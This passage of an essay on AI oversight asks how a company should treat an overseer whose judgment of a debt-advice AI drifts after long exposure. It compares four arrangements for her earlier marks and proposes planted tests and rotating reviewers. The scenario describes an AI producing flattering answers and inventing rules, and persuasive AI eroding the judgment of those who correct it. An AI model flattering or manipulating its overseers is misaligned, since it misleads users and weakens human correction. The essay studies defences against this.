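Writers on AI alignment worry about a larger version of this problem, in which AI damages the judgment of everyone who is supposed to correct it. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that people might solve alignment in a narrow sense but still lack the philosophical competence to protect their own reflection from persuasive AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks a defence may require "solving metaphilosophy" (roughly, understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good). Dai expects this could take decades, and thinks that without a long pause in AI development, at least one risk of this kind will probably remain unacceptably high.

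*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems in AI safety, includes *distributional shift* in people. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and human values may also fail in situations unlike those that formed them. One of the list's examples is that power "corrupts (or reveals)".

Distributional shift is a reason to doubt both sets of Nadia's marks. She made the first set before the system could corrupt her, which may count in their favour, but she was marking answers unlike any she had judged before. The case for the earlier self is weaker still if power only reveals what somebody was always like, because then their earlier self was no better and had just never been tested.

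Some alignment researchers are more hopeful, and think that any AI clever enough to choose manipulative messages should be matched by another that can recognise them. This second system could predict how each answer would affect Nadia, and warn her if the answers kept pushing her towards approval. But good evidence can also push people steadily in one direction, so the cases about court deadlines might set off the same warning as the flattery.

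Some researchers have also discussed having AI systems learn from people in safe, familiar surroundings. Critics answer that people who are in a situation often understand it better than those who think about it from a distance. Defenders can reply that the sheltered people would be free to have new experiences once they felt ready. This version protects people's judgment by letting them control how fast they meet new things, instead of by keeping them ignorant. Ammann's Daniel had similar control because he could stop listening to jazz. For Nadia, it would mean starting slowly, taking breaks and talking to people who disagree with her.

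### Four arrangements for Nadia's marks

Choosing a rule for Nadia means extending arguments about other cases, because the literature on advance directives isn't about AI overseers and the experiments on changing judgments weren't about precedent autonomy. The company could treat her first marks as evidence for a reviewer, as a default that she must justify leaving, as a veto on any loosening of standards, or as final. The table shows what would probably happen to the answers she now marks differently.

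| Role of her first marks | 12 deadline answers | 24 flattering answers | 6 answers with invented rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Probably allowed | Depends on the reviewer | Blocked |
| Default | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Veto on loosening | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Final | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

Using the first marks as evidence doesn't bind anyone, so it needs little justification. A reviewer sees both sets of marks, reads Nadia's reasons and decides. But if the reviewer has also worked with the system for months, or wants to release a new version by Friday, they will probably choose the latest marks, and the first marks would then have no effect when they were most needed.

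If the first mark is treated as a default, it stands until Nadia persuades someone who hasn't worked with the system that it should change. She could do this for the deadlines by showing that person the court cases. She has nothing to show for the flattering answers, so they stay blocked. This resembles the rule on undue influence, which also requires an explanation for the suspicious change.

The default undervalues skill that people can't put into words, and an experienced overseer may have a lot of it. It also favours whoever argues best, and Nadia could ask the system itself for arguments in favour of flattery. The company could reduce this second problem by asking for evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether users who got the flattering answers later missed more payments. It should also immediately block the answers that contain invented rules, since users might rely on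 them while Nadia prepares her case.

A veto on loosening avoids that delay. Nadia can reject new answers immediately, but she can't approve anything she once rejected. English medical law has a similar asymmetry between advance refusals and advance requests. But the useful deadline answers stay blocked, so some users will miss their hearings. A veto makes sense under the formula above only when allowing a bad answer is so much worse than blocking a good one that even a well-supported change of mind doesn't justify lifting the block.

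Vetoes also accumulate. Suppose every overseer's first marks carry a veto, and each new overseer wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, independently of the others. After ten overseers, about 40% of good answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would be blocked. The company could reduce this by having people mark the answers on two different days before they start, and counting only the rejections they repeat. It could also let vetoes expire.

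It also isn't always obvious what counts as loosening. If Nadia once rejected an answer for discussing bankruptcy too bluntly and now accepts it, she has relaxed her standard for tact but may have raised her standard for frankness. Somebody would have to use their own present values to decide which standard the veto protected.

Making the first marks final gives the worst result, because the company would keep approving invented rules that Nadia has since learned to spot. No ratio of harms can justify this policy, since it preserves both approvals and rejections however strong the evidence against them. Even if nobody's later judgment could be trusted, the company would do better to ask a new person who hadn't worked with the system than to rely on marks Nadia made when she knew almost nothing about debt advice.

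### Are any of these justified as Ulysses contracts?

P had been through many episodes of mania when he asked for early treatment, but Nadia had no experience of the system when she made her first marks. Nor has any independent assessor found that her judgment is impaired. Prior experience and an independent finding of impairment do much to justify overriding P, and none of the four arrangements meets either condition at the start. This matters little if her first marks are only evidence, since nobody overrides her. It is a serious objection to making them final, and a fairly serious one to a veto.

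The company could do better on other conditions. Before Nadia starts, it could ask her what should happen if her standards slip, so that she foresees the conflict and agrees to the rule. Her agreement might not be entirely free if the job depended on it. A default or a veto could last for six months and then need renewal, whereas final marks have no end date. The rule would give users little protection if Nadia could cancel it alone, so someone independent would have to hold that power. But the company is only declining to act on some of her opinions about other people's lives, which needs much less justification than detaining her or medicating her against her will.

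She could even have something like P's recovery. If she spent two months on other work and then marked the answers again, she might go back to rejecting the flattering ones, which would suggest that her approval had depended on daily contact with the system. If she still approved them, the result would be harder to interpret, because the changes the Hong Kong chatbot produced lasted at least two weeks and nobody knows how long they would persist.

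Planted tests could provide the missing evidence that Nadia's judgment had become impaired. An engineer could write deliberately manipulative answers and mix them in with the others. If Nadia caught 45 out of 50 in her first month but only 30 out of 50 in her eighth, the company would have evidence that she had become worse at detecting this kind of fault, whatever she thought of her own performance. It would then have a much better reason to rely on her earlier marks for similar answers, at least until someone else had reviewed those answers.

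### Other people's unexposed judgments

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends several protections that don't rely on an overseer's judgment at the time, including breaks, rotation between tasks, separate roles, planted tests and audits. It argues that these remain effective even as that judgment gets worse. It also recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to check the AI's work. However, auditors who have spent as long with the system as Nadia has may have stopped noticing the same things.

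In the medical cases, nobody else's instructions can replace the ones a woman with dementia gave earlier, because it is her life. Nadia's job, by contrast, doesn't require the unexposed judgment to be hers, so the company can rotate in new people to mark the answers every few months. They will know about current law and the current version of the system, which she could not have taken into account when she first marked the answers. Their judgments would also be less likely to preserve one person's early prejudices.

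The new people would make some of Nadia's old mistakes. Many would reject the deadline answers, as she did, and she would have to explain the court hearings to them. If she could convince people who had not spent eight months with the system, using court records instead of the system's own arguments, the company would have good reason to trust her change of mind about those answers. If they still objected to the flattery after hearing her out, the company should keep the flattering answers blocked.
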